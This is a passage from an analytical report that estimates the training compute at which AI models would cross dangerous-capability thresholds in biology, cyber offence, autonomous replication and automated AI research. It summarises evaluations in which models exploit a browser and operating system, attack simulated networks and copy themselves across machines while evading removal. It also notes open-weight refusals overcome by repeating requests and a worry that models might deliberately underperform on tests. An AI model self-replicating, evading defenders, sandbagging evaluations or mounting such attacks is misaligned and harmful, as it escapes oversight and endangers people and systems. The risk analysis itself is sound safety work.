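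Testing at this level is slow because it depends on scarce specialists. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, notes that Anthropic's conclusion depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for CB-2 that MCNAIR knows of dates from May 2026.

OpenAI's November 2026 tests have similar limits. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's account of two leading experts in pandemic science who tried to get dangerous ideas from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They concluded that the model was weak at inventing new threats, but OpenAI had told them to use short, open-ended prompts, as an attacker without specialized knowledge would. OpenAI's Critical level concerns experts, who might get more out of the model with a detailed research plan.

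A model would also reach OpenAI's Critical level by completing the whole process without a person. An outside firm, Sequitur Research, tested how much of a harmless laboratory project GPT-6.2 Astra could run in a simulation. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for a concerning result, so even a strong score could not show that the model had reached Critical.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) found mixed changes in biological ability compared with earlier models and no distinct step up. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the models deserve the Critical label for biology, though he is not confident. Among other things, he worries that a model that recognizes a test might deliberately do badly on it.

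The expert curve therefore has no upper end. Its lower end is the compute of the strongest models that fell short, a figure the companies keep secret. The curve may also level off below 1 if language models trained with current methods never become good enough at this work, but Anthropic's hesitation over Mythos 5 makes this less likely than it would have seemed a year earlier.

### What developers have declared about cyber offence

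OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and, again as a precaution, treated it as its first High model in cyber offence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* later placed the GPT-5.6 models at High but below Critical, because they could find flaws and build parts of an attack but could not carry out a full attack on their own.

In August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, an unreleased model. About three weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached that level. Astra had built a working attack on a well-protected web browser that escaped the browser's defences and ran commands on the computer. It had also combined several unknown flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. In another test, it found and used two unreported flaws.

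This is much better evidence than OpenAI had for its first biology declaration, because the tests closely resembled real attacks. A tester can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated machine and see whether the attack works. Nobody can responsibly run the equivalent test for a biological weapon, so biologists have to infer the danger from harmless substitutes, written answers and tests of separate steps.

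A strict reader of the Critical definition could still say that the level has not been reached. The definition refers to "many" well-protected critical systems, and the strongest published examples involve one browser and one operating system. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports results for Astra's successors, which OpenAI also rates as Critical. On 20 recent browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice, the main goal of an attack, in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But in tests by the security firm Irregular, no model broke into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

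### AISI's cyber tests

AISI measures cyber ability partly by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, then did much better than either trend predicted.

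AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, could complete 16-minute tasks at 80% reliability. At the February rate, the 4.9 doublings from there to 8-hour tasks would take 23 months, until August 2027. But in April 2026, Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks longer than 8 hours on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best cyber model of its day, so starting from it exaggerates the error, but the trend would still have predicted these abilities far too late.

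What the jump means for onset compute depends on its cause, which outsiders cannot determine. If Anthropic and OpenAI simply trained much larger models, the onset compute for 8-hour tasks is high, and a compute ceiling would have prevented the jump. If they found better methods, onset compute fell sharply within a few months, and a ceiling that was safe in February might have been too high by April.

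AISI also runs simulated attacks on whole networks. The best known is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. In AISI's later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the gap could easily be due to chance. The newer Mythos Preview also completed the attack on a second, previously unsolved network in 3 of 10 attempts.

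A capability threshold for cyber offence can reasonably use a lower success rate, such as 30%, than one for biology, because failed cyber attempts are easier to repeat. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. One attempt with Claude Opus 4.5, at the token limit that AISI allowed, cost about $85. In biology, a single failed attempt can take a novice weeks of work.

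The simulated networks are easier than real ones in some respects, because the model starts with access, no defenders respond, and setting off an alert carries no penalty. On a real network, failed attempts might warn the victim, which would make repetition less useful. But the tests may also understate what models can do, because performance was probably still improving when attempts reached AISI's token limit. An estimate of onset compute for cyber offence should therefore include how much compute the attacker can use to run the model, as well as how much went into training it.

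### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, offer a way to put numbers on the cyber threshold, because their training compute is often public.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading open-weight models with earlier closed models. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI therefore puts the open-weight lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

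GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cyber offence. By June, anyone could download a model that matched it on AISI's short tasks. AISI found that the open models' safeguards posed little obstacle, and that repeating requests was enough to overcome the few refusals from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The lag may grow. AISI's estimate covers progress up to February 2026, before the jump in April. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a later joint test by AISI and its US counterpart found Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at cyber offence but well behind the leading American models.

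### From cyber results to compute

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the more useful of AISI's two models here, because its compute is public. It uses about 49 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on about 33 trillion tokens. The usual rule gives

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

which is 25.0 on the log10 scale and agrees with Epoch AI's figure. On AISI's short tasks, the model was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier, in November 2025. So 10^25 FLOP was enough, in April 2026, to reach Opus 4.5's level on those tasks, whatever Anthropic had spent on training Opus 4.5. This upper bound did not require any secret information.

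Estimating the High level requires extending the calculation from Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.3-Codex, which came three months later. Frontier training runs have grown by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and better methods add another 0.78 on the sixfold estimate. At the combined rate of about 1.5 orders a year, three months of progress adds up to 0.37 orders. Matching GPT-5.3-Codex in April 2026 would then have taken about 10^25.4 FLOP.

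Results on the simulated networks suggest a higher figure of at least 10^25.6 FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out five months before GPT-5.3-Codex, and five months of progress is worth about 0.6 orders of magnitude. The difference between the two results shows that a model can match another on short tasks without matching it in a long attack.

Both figures correspond to the ability of GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI classified as High only as a precaution. If no model reached that level until Astra demonstrated its abilities in September 2026, the calculation has to cover ten months of progress after Opus 4.5 instead of three. That adds 1.2 orders of magnitude to the starting point and gives 10^26.2 FLOP. A reasonable range for the High level in April 2026 is therefore about 10^25.4 to 10^26.2 FLOP, before allowing for errors in the conversion.

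Those errors could be large. The conversion assumes steady progress, but AISI saw a jump in April. It also assumes that DeepSeek's training recipe was close to the best available. If a better recipe existed, the true onset compute was lower.

Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, could have the opposite effect. The Decoder raises it as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's results. A distilled model gets some of its ability from the compute used to train its teacher, but the usual rule counts only the student's compute. If a ceiling had prevented anyone from training the teacher, the student might have needed much more compute to reach the same level. An open-weight model is therefore good evidence of what 10^25 FLOP can produce today, but weaker evidence of what it could have produced if no one had ever trained a larger model.

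Even a rough compute range for the Critical level in September 2026 spans almost three orders of magnitude, mostly because OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's training compute. If Astra's training run followed the fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4's 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, it would have used about 10^27.5 FLOP. The low end comes from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is well short of Astra's abilities. It was at 10^25 FLOP in April, and an equally capable model in September would have needed about 10^24.7 FLOP. AISI's cyber results cannot provide the missing estimate for biology either, since AISI warns against applying its comparison to other capabilities.

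### Which threshold is more uncertain

The time between the first precautionary declaration and the first convincing demonstration roughly measures how uncertain each milder level is. For cyber offence it was at most seven months, from February to September 2026, or 0.9 orders of magnitude at 1.5 orders a year. For biology, OpenAI made its declaration in July 2025, and by December 2026, 17 months later, there had been no public demonstration that novices could do the work much better with AI. The biology gap is therefore at least 2.1 orders.

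Which capability crosses its threshold first also depends on the severity level. OpenAI declared High for biology before cyber offence, but it has declared Critical only for cyber offence. An analyst who wants to prevent High capability might therefore expect biology to cross first, while one concerned only with Critical would expect cyber offence to.

A wider curve matters most at low amounts of compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the onset compute for the High cyber level in April 2026 follows a normal curve on the log10 scale with a median of 25.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Suppose the novice level in biology has a median of 26.4, four times as much compute, but a standard deviation of 1.2. These figures are judgements loosely based on the ranges above.

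| Ceiling (FLOP) | Chance that cyber offence is crossed | Chance that biology is crossed |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | below 0.01% | 2% |
| 10^25 | 2% | 12% |
| 10^26 | 69% | 37% |

The cyber offence threshold has the lower median, and above about 10^25.5 FLOP it is more likely to be crossed than the biology threshold. Below that point, biology is the greater risk because much less is known about its threshold. Narrowing the biology curve would therefore be more useful for setting a cautious ceiling than running another cyber test. Repeating the trial by Hong and colleagues with current models and more people could narrow it. At the success rate they saw without AI, an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success would require roughly 300 participants in each group, about four times as many as they had.

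## Autonomous replication and automated AI research as thresholds

Autonomous replication and automated AI research have less settled definitions than biological uplift and cyber offence. Much of the disagreement about whether models are close to either threshold comes from people using the same words for different levels of ability.

### What counts as replication

A model replicates autonomously when, without human help, it obtains computers or the money to rent them, copies itself onto them and keeps running there. To copy itself, it must get hold of its own weights, move them and start a working copy. That copy must then keep running while people try to find and remove it. Barnett adds the ability to adapt to new obstacles and calls the whole set autonomous replication and adaptation.

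A model needs all of these abilities to replicate autonomously, so the onset compute for autonomous replication is that of whichever ability requires the most compute. A model that copies itself easily but cannot avoid removal has not crossed the threshold.

Barnett points out that some systems might spread widely while remaining far from able to cause large-scale harm, so it is unclear whether replication belongs on the list of dangers. If an analyst counts replication as dangerous only in a model that can also mount serious cyberattacks, the onset compute of that combination is at least as high as that of cyber offence alone. Cyber offence is already on the list, so adding the combination can never lower the minimum. Replication affects the first crossing only if uncontrolled spread is unacceptable in itself, perhaps because nobody could reverse it.

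### AISI's component tests

AISI tests the parts of replication separately with its RepliBench benchmark. The tests run in a sealed environment, and AISI simulates outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers where it can. The success rate rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, but AISI cautions that the gains have appeared only in controlled, simplified environments.

According to AISI, a model that cannot perform all the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but a model that can perform them all might still be unable to. A failure on RepliBench is therefore stronger evidence than a pass, unlike in most capability tests. A failure supports a lower bound on onset compute, but a pass sets no bound, so the benchmark becomes less informative as models improve.

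A model that succeeds at each part of a task 60% of the time would also complete the whole task less often. If it could obtain resources, copy itself and persist with a 60% chance each, independently, it would manage all three in 0.6^3, or about 22%, of attempts. It could try again after a failure, but on a real network a failure might alert someone.

The rise in scores seems to be part of a general improvement. AISI found that over a similar period, the success rate on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% to over 40%. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark with separate levels for replication and persistence, cites earlier evidence that more capable models reach more of the milestones on the way to replication. If that pattern holds, a cap on training compute would limit the ability to replicate along with general ability.

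*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) compares the original RepliBench study with a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues, which tested fewer but more complete scenarios. It rates RepliBench as weak evidence against models being able to replicate autonomously, and the Pan experiment as weak evidence for it. Neither study showed a model replicating for a sustained period despite realistic obstacles.

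### Copying files and surviving in the world

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a safety group in Berkeley, announced that AI models had copied themselves to other machines without human help. One was Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. tportal's *AI modeli sami provaljivali u računala i širili se bez ljudske pomoći* reports that it spread through four computers in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. The last copy was still active when the researchers stopped the experiment. Qwen3.6-27B produced working copies in 33% of attempts, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 19%.

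Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its tests, in which Palisade had it install a Qwen model because Claude's own weights are not public. To replicate itself, a closed model would first have to steal its weights from its developer, and the experiment did not include that step.

A small open model can "self-replicate" in the sense that it can move files to another machine and start a working copy there. But the researchers deliberately weakened the target machines, whereas most real networks have monitoring and other defences. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compares many such test environments to "soft jelly". He adds that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable.

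Let a be the number of new working copies that each copy makes per day, and b the fraction of copies that defenders remove per day. The population grows only if a is greater than b. If it would double every four days without interference, a is ln 2 / 4, or about 0.17, and the copies die out if they last less than 1/a, or about six days, on average. If real machines are harder to enter and a falls to a third of that value, copies have to last more than 17 days on average for the population to grow. A copying experiment measures a under favourable conditions and does not measure b.

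Zhou and Freeman (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, considered replication on cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes and smart ovens, where b might be low, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match this by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They also think such a replicator would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point, though its numbers might take days to double.

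The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports critics' objections that the experiments were too simple and that the controlling model ran elsewhere. The second objection is important because a model that runs on a server while it takes over household devices has not copied itself to those devices. Qazinform's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI* adds that the experiments simplified the task of gaining access, and quotes Zhou and Freeman as admitting, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

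Models of the same size can be above the threshold in one test and below it in another because the tasks differ. A 27-billion-parameter model completed a chain of copies in May, when Palisade used prepared computers, but models of that size failed from start to finish in October, when Zhou and Freeman used unfamiliar household hardware.

### What the replication tests imply for compute

Palisade's results can give a rough upper bound for copying alone. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B uses about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters for each token (the "A10B" in its name). If Alibaba trained both Qwen models on 33 trillion tokens, the number DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the usual rule gives 5.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the 27-billion-parameter model and 2.0 × 10^24 for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, or 24.7 and 24.3 on the log10 scale. The model with less estimated training compute was also worse at copying itself,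 but two models from different generations are weak evidence of a trend.

The figure is slightly higher for the whole sequence on household devices. If GLM-5.2 took about as much training compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 10^25 FLOP was enough in June 2026 under simplified conditions. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the same ability would need about 10^24.6 FLOP by December. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 33 trillion tokens takes 10^24.8 FLOP, so Zhou and Freeman's projection for the end of the year roughly matches the efficiency trend.

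None of these experiments sets an upper bound for the full definition, because none showed a model surviving while people tried to remove it. The lower bound is weak because, although anyone can download models trained with about 10^25 FLOP and no one has demonstrated a full replicator, few people may have seriously tried to build one. Better monitoring would also raise the onset compute without any change to the models. The curve for replication should therefore be wide, with some probability close to 10^25 FLOP.

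### Competing definitions of automated AI research

AI companies define automated research by the work a model can do or by how much it speeds up progress. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is sustained and can be attributed to AI. The most advanced stage is full automation, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes as a system that designs and develops its own successor without people.

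In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) proposed two further thresholds after a workshop with 20 experts. They distinguish between AI automating a laboratory's work and AI improving quickly to a catastrophic level, because either could happen without the other.

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Research intern (OpenAI) | Well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days |
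| Most research automated (Clymer and colleagues) | Giving up AI agents would cost a laboratory more productivity than dismissing half its engineers and researchers |
| Sustained doubling (Anthropic) | AI progress at twice its earlier pace, because of AI |
| Automated researcher (OpenAI) | Advances deep learning and alignment research under human supervision |
| Rapid improvement (Clymer and colleagues) | Agents reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for instance within a year, with little compute and a handful of helpers |
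| Full automation (Anthropic) | Designs and develops its own successor without people |

The rapid-improvement threshold is the easiest to compare with biology and cyber offence, because its definition includes an amount of harm. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people, far more severe than the thousands of deaths or injuries in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. Clymer and colleagues think this threshold may never be crossed, so its curve could level off below 1.

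"Little compute" in that definition means less than 100 times what leading developers use for training. A ceiling on each model's training compute would not necessarily keep agents from using that much. They could do 99 separate runs just below the ceiling, learn something from each, and still stay within the definition.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" is even less precise. In a note published by METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do on their own, two researchers found at least three uses. Some people mean any feedback from better models to better research, some mean feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others mean a process with no people in it. Recursive self-improvement has already begun in the first sense but not in the third.

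### What the companies report about themselves

Most figures on automated AI research are self-reported, and outsiders cannot check the underlying records. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, uses a scale by Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading, or AL4, means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, and Anthropic found no work at AL5.

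Anthropic also reported, in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, that it had seen no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The two findings are compatible. Suppose the index measures shares of working time and researchers do their tasks one after another. If AI completed its 26% instantly and did not help with the rest, the remaining work would still take 74% of the original time. The whole would go 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. In a more generous example, AI makes the 26% ten times faster and another 64% 1.3 times faster:

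1 / (0.26 / 10 + 0.64 / 1.3 + 0.10) = 1.6

This is close to an outside estimate for Claude Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that the effect on labour was like having the same staff work about 1.55 times as fast, rather than the fourfold gain in its title. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so progress speeds up less than labour does. If labour and compute contribute equally, each with an exponent of one half, 1.55 times the labour gives 1.24 times the progress, and doubling progress would take four times the labour.

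OpenAI's figures also show heavy use of agents, but not how much faster research moves as a result. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began, but the company's computing power had also grown. More than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI warns that the overall pace of progress probably won't match these numbers.

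METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion, largely because of evidence that appeared later, but considered Anthropic's own evidence inadequate. The company's staff survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that research could accelerate greatly before it was fully automated.

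### An independent test of open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could replace researchers on a whole project. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use, further credits for computing hardware and full web access. The papers' original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

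Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Their own automated reviews never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach, and abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours.

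More money would probably not have helped these agents, since each used less than half of its model budget. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that the agent software caused them.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The sample was also only two questions, and an agent that could answer half of all such questions would fail both a quarter of the time. At the 95% confidence level, the result only excludes success rates above 78%. Stronger models have since come out.

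Earlier studies had given a more favourable impression. An AI-written paper scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop in 2025, but it was one of three submissions. Kirgis and colleagues note that a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again.

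An agent can therefore meet OpenAI's definition of an intern and still fail this test. Under that definition, the agent works on well-defined tasks while people choose the questions and judge the answers. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on much of the judgement that the definition leaves to people.

### Why the feedback is not yet self-sustaining

Better models can speed up the research that produces the next models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* breaks this feedback into links and assigns each an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop, so one low elasticity can weaken a whole loop. The paper's rough calculation suggests that the feedback is getting stronger but is not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

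In the note METR published, two of the authors write that the least certain link is how much an increase in ability speeds up algorithmic progress. They list several possible bottlenecks, including data and computing power for experiments, but do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same idea as a reproduction number, R. In a simplified version, an improvement of one unit leads to R more units in the next development cycle, R² in the one after, and so on. If R is 0.9, the gains eventually add up to 10 units, but if R is 1.1, they grow without limit. After one more cycle, however, the totals are 1.9 and 2.1, which a company would struggle to tell apart. A system can therefore become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible.

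### The objection from gradual change

A critic could argue that AI research has no threshold because it speeds up gradually. Anthropic's index rose from 1% to 26% without anything obvious happening at any point. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, expects friction to keep the trend closer to linear than exponential, because adding more agents and compute to a problem produces more loss and repetition. Clymer and colleagues declined to propose a specific metric for their rapid-improvement threshold, partly because it is hard to tell whether a gradual trend will continue.

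The objection is correct that there is no natural threshold, but setting a ceiling still requires choosing one. A legal blood-alcohol limit is useful even though drinking impairs driving gradually. The drawback is that the result depends heavily on where the threshold is set.

OpenAI's own dates give a sense of how heavily. It places the automated researcher 18 months after the research intern. At the combined rate of about 1.5 orders of magnitude a year for larger training runs and better methods, that gap is worth 2.2 orders. Suppose, for illustration, that the intern level in September 2026 had a median onset compute of 10^26.7 FLOP, the amount that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The automated researcher would then be at 10^28.9. A sustained doubling might be in between, say at 10^27.7. With a standard deviation of one order of magnitude for each, the chances of a crossing are:

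| Ceiling (FLOP) | Research intern | Sustained doubling | Automated researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 4% | 0.3% | below 0.01% |
| 10^26 | 24% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 10^27 | 62% | 24% | 3% |

At a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, setting the AI research threshold at the intern level instead of the automated researcher raises the chance of crossing it by a factor of more than 100. If the other three capabilities each had a 5% chance of crossing their thresholds and all four were independent, the chance of at least one crossing would be 35% with the intern level and 14% with the automated researcher.

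The distance between levels is uncertain. A 2023 model by Tom Davidson, summarized in the LessWrong post *The AI explosion might never happen*, estimated the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. The median was 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. At 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, the median corresponds to a compute gap of 4.3 orders of magnitude, and the lower end to 1.2. The gap may be larger, since progress would probably speed up along the way.

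The research intern level is too mild for a ceiling that has to prevent catastrophes, because people still direct and judge the work. Full automation is too severe because, as METR argued in its review, progress could become dangerously fast while people were still involved. A sustained doubling is a reasonable compromise, but nobody has shown that the danger begins there. The definition should also specify how long the doubling must last, because one that lasts a few months is much less serious than one that is self-reinforcing.

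A harder version of the objection is that the threshold may depend on more than the model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that the change to self-amplifying progress need not happen at any particular level of capability, because it also depends on how long a development cycle takes and how well improvements carry over to the next model. Two companies could therefore use the same model with only one of them above the threshold. A definition that sets a capability level would also need to describe the organization that uses the model.

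### Agent software and running time

As with cyber offence, a larger running budget can lower the onset compute of both abilities without anyone training a larger model. Better agent software, the programs that let a model use tools and act, can do the same.

If each tenfold increase in running compute could replace half an order of magnitude of training compute, a developer who used 100 times as much compute to run the model could reach the same level with a tenth of the training compute. An onset at 10^27 FLOP of training compute would then fall to 10^26. This exchange rate is invented, and Kirgis and colleagues' experience suggests that it may be close to zero for open-ended research, where agents did not use the time and money they had.

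For narrower research tasks, a large running budget is more useful, and the leading companies have one. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. A ceiling on training compute would not limit that number, and might increase it. When OpenAI placed extra security restrictions on its Astra model in August, the computing power assigned to Astra-class work in the training workloads it analysed fell by a further 59%. Work on other models used about 85% of the freed computing power. A developer that could no longer train larger models would probably redirect its chips in a similar way, to run more experiments on smaller models and more agents.

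A replicating model has far less compute available, because it can run only on machines that it rents or takes over. It must also be small enough to move without attracting attention. Extra running time is therefore less likely to make up for a lack of training, unless the model has already spread widely.

Each curve should be labelled with the running budget it assumes. For AI research, the cautious assumption is the budget of the largest company, with the best agent software available. For replication, it is the hardware a model could realistically obtain for itself. Under these assumptions, the two curves will probably differ in shape at low amounts of compute. Open-weight models trained with around 10^25 FLOP can already complete a simplified form of replication, so the full ability might need only a little more. A crossing at 10^25 FLOP is much less likely for AI research, because much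 larger closed models have apparently not produced a sustained doubling of AI progress, even with tens of thousands of agents.

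## How dependence among the thresholds changes the first crossing

The rough curves for the four capabilities are not enough to determine the chance that at least one appears below a given compute ceiling. If each has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one is anywhere from 5% to 20%. The answer depends on how much a low onset compute for one capability should make an analyst expect low ones for the others.

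Uncertainty about the efficiency of the best training methods affects all four thresholds. Other unknowns each affect only one, such as how much manual skill a novice needs in the laboratory or how quickly defenders find a replicating model.

### Two correlations that are easy to confuse

The first crossing depends on correlations in an analyst's uncertainty about the thresholds. On a given date, each capability has only one onset compute, but its value is unknown. A natural argument for correlated thresholds is that a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. That is a different correlation, measured by comparing two test scores across many existing models.

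The correlation between models' scores in two domains can be high while the correlation between the danger thresholds is zero, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose that every model's scores in biology and cyber offence rose exactly in line with the logarithm of its training compute. The scores would be perfectly correlated, but the analyst might not know how high a biology score a model needs to help a novice, or how high a cyber score it needs to break into a protected network. If those two unknowns are unrelated, learning that the cyber threshold is low shouldn't change the analyst's estimate of the biology threshold.

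In the opposite case, half of all developers focus on biology and the other half on cyber offence, so models that are good at one are poor at the other. If all the developers use the same basic methods and nobody knows how efficient those methods can become, the two thresholds are still likely to be both low or both high.

### A model with one shared factor

The simplest model of this dependence splits the uncertainty about each threshold into a shared part and a specific part:

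Ci = mi − E + Si

As before, Ci is the onset compute of capability i on the log10 scale, and mi is its central estimate. E is the shared error, the number of orders of magnitude by which the best training methods are more efficient than expected. If they turn out to be ten times more efficient, E is 1 and every threshold falls by one order of magnitude. Si covers everything that affects only capability i. E and the Si are independent of one another and average zero.

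The formula that Ho and colleagues use for capability, k log F + b, leads to the same structure. Solving it for compute gives

log F = (required score − b) / k

An error in b, the quality of the algorithms and data, moves every threshold by the same amount, while an error in one capability's required score moves only that capability's threshold. An error in k also affects every threshold, but it has a larger effect on those far above today's models, a difference the simple model leaves out.

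*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) provides some support for a shared efficiency term. It compares 77 models from 21 families, each a set of models built in the same way at different sizes. Within each family, general capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, but the families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability.

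If all the specific parts have the same variance (the square of the standard deviation), the correlation between any two thresholds is

ρ = var(E) / (var(E) + var(S))

For example, if the shared part has a standard deviation of 0.4 orders of magnitude and each specific part has a standard deviation of 0.8, the correlation is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.64), or 0.2.

If the specific variances differ, the correlation between two thresholds is var(E) divided by the product of their total standard deviations. The shared variance, var(E), cannot exceed the total variance of the narrower curve, which limits how strongly a narrow curve and a wide one can be correlated. The illustrative curves for April 2026 had standard deviations of 0.4 for cyber offence and 1.2 for biology, so their correlation is at most 0.4² / (0.4 × 1.2), or 0.33. Most of the uncertainty about biology must be specific to biology.

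### The effect on the first crossing

Once E has a known value, only the specific parts are uncertain, and they are independent. The product rule for independent thresholds therefore works for each value of E, and averaging over all the values gives the overall risk. For four capabilities with normal curves and the same separate probability,

P(M ≤ c) = 1 − ∫ φ(z) × [Φ((h − √ρ × z) / √(1 − ρ))]^4 dz

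z is E measured in standard deviations, and the integral runs over all values of z. φ is the standard normal density, and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The ceiling is h standard deviations below the central estimates, and h is 1.645 when each capability has a 5% chance.

With a correlation of 0.5, the expression inside Φ is 2.33 − z. If efficiency is as expected, z is 0, each threshold has a 1% chance of being below the ceiling, and the chance that at least one is below it is 3.9%. If efficiency is two standard deviations better than expected, z is 2, and these chances rise to 37% and 84%. Most of the risk therefore comes from cases where training is more efficient than expected, and in those cases several thresholds are often crossed together.

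| Correlation between thresholds | Chance that at least one of four is crossed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5% |
| 0.2 | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 14.4% |
| 0.7 | 12.0% |
| 0.9 | 8.8% |
| 1 | 5% |

Readers can check these figures in a spreadsheet. For a correlation of 0.5, they can evaluate the expression under the integral from z = −5 to z = 5 in steps of 0.5, add the results, multiply the sum by 0.5 and subtract the product from 1 to get 14.4%.

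The risk falls slowly at first as the correlation between thresholds rises. A correlation of 0.5 removes less than a third of the difference in risk between independence and perfect dependence, and 0.7 removes only about half. An analyst therefore needs evidence of a very strong correlation to justify a much higher ceiling by dependence.

In some cases dependence hardly matters. At 10^25 FLOP, the illustrative curves give a 2% chance that the cyber offence threshold has been crossed and a 12% chance for biology. The chance that at least one has been crossed must be between 12% and about 14%, whatever the correlation.

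### Slepian's inequality

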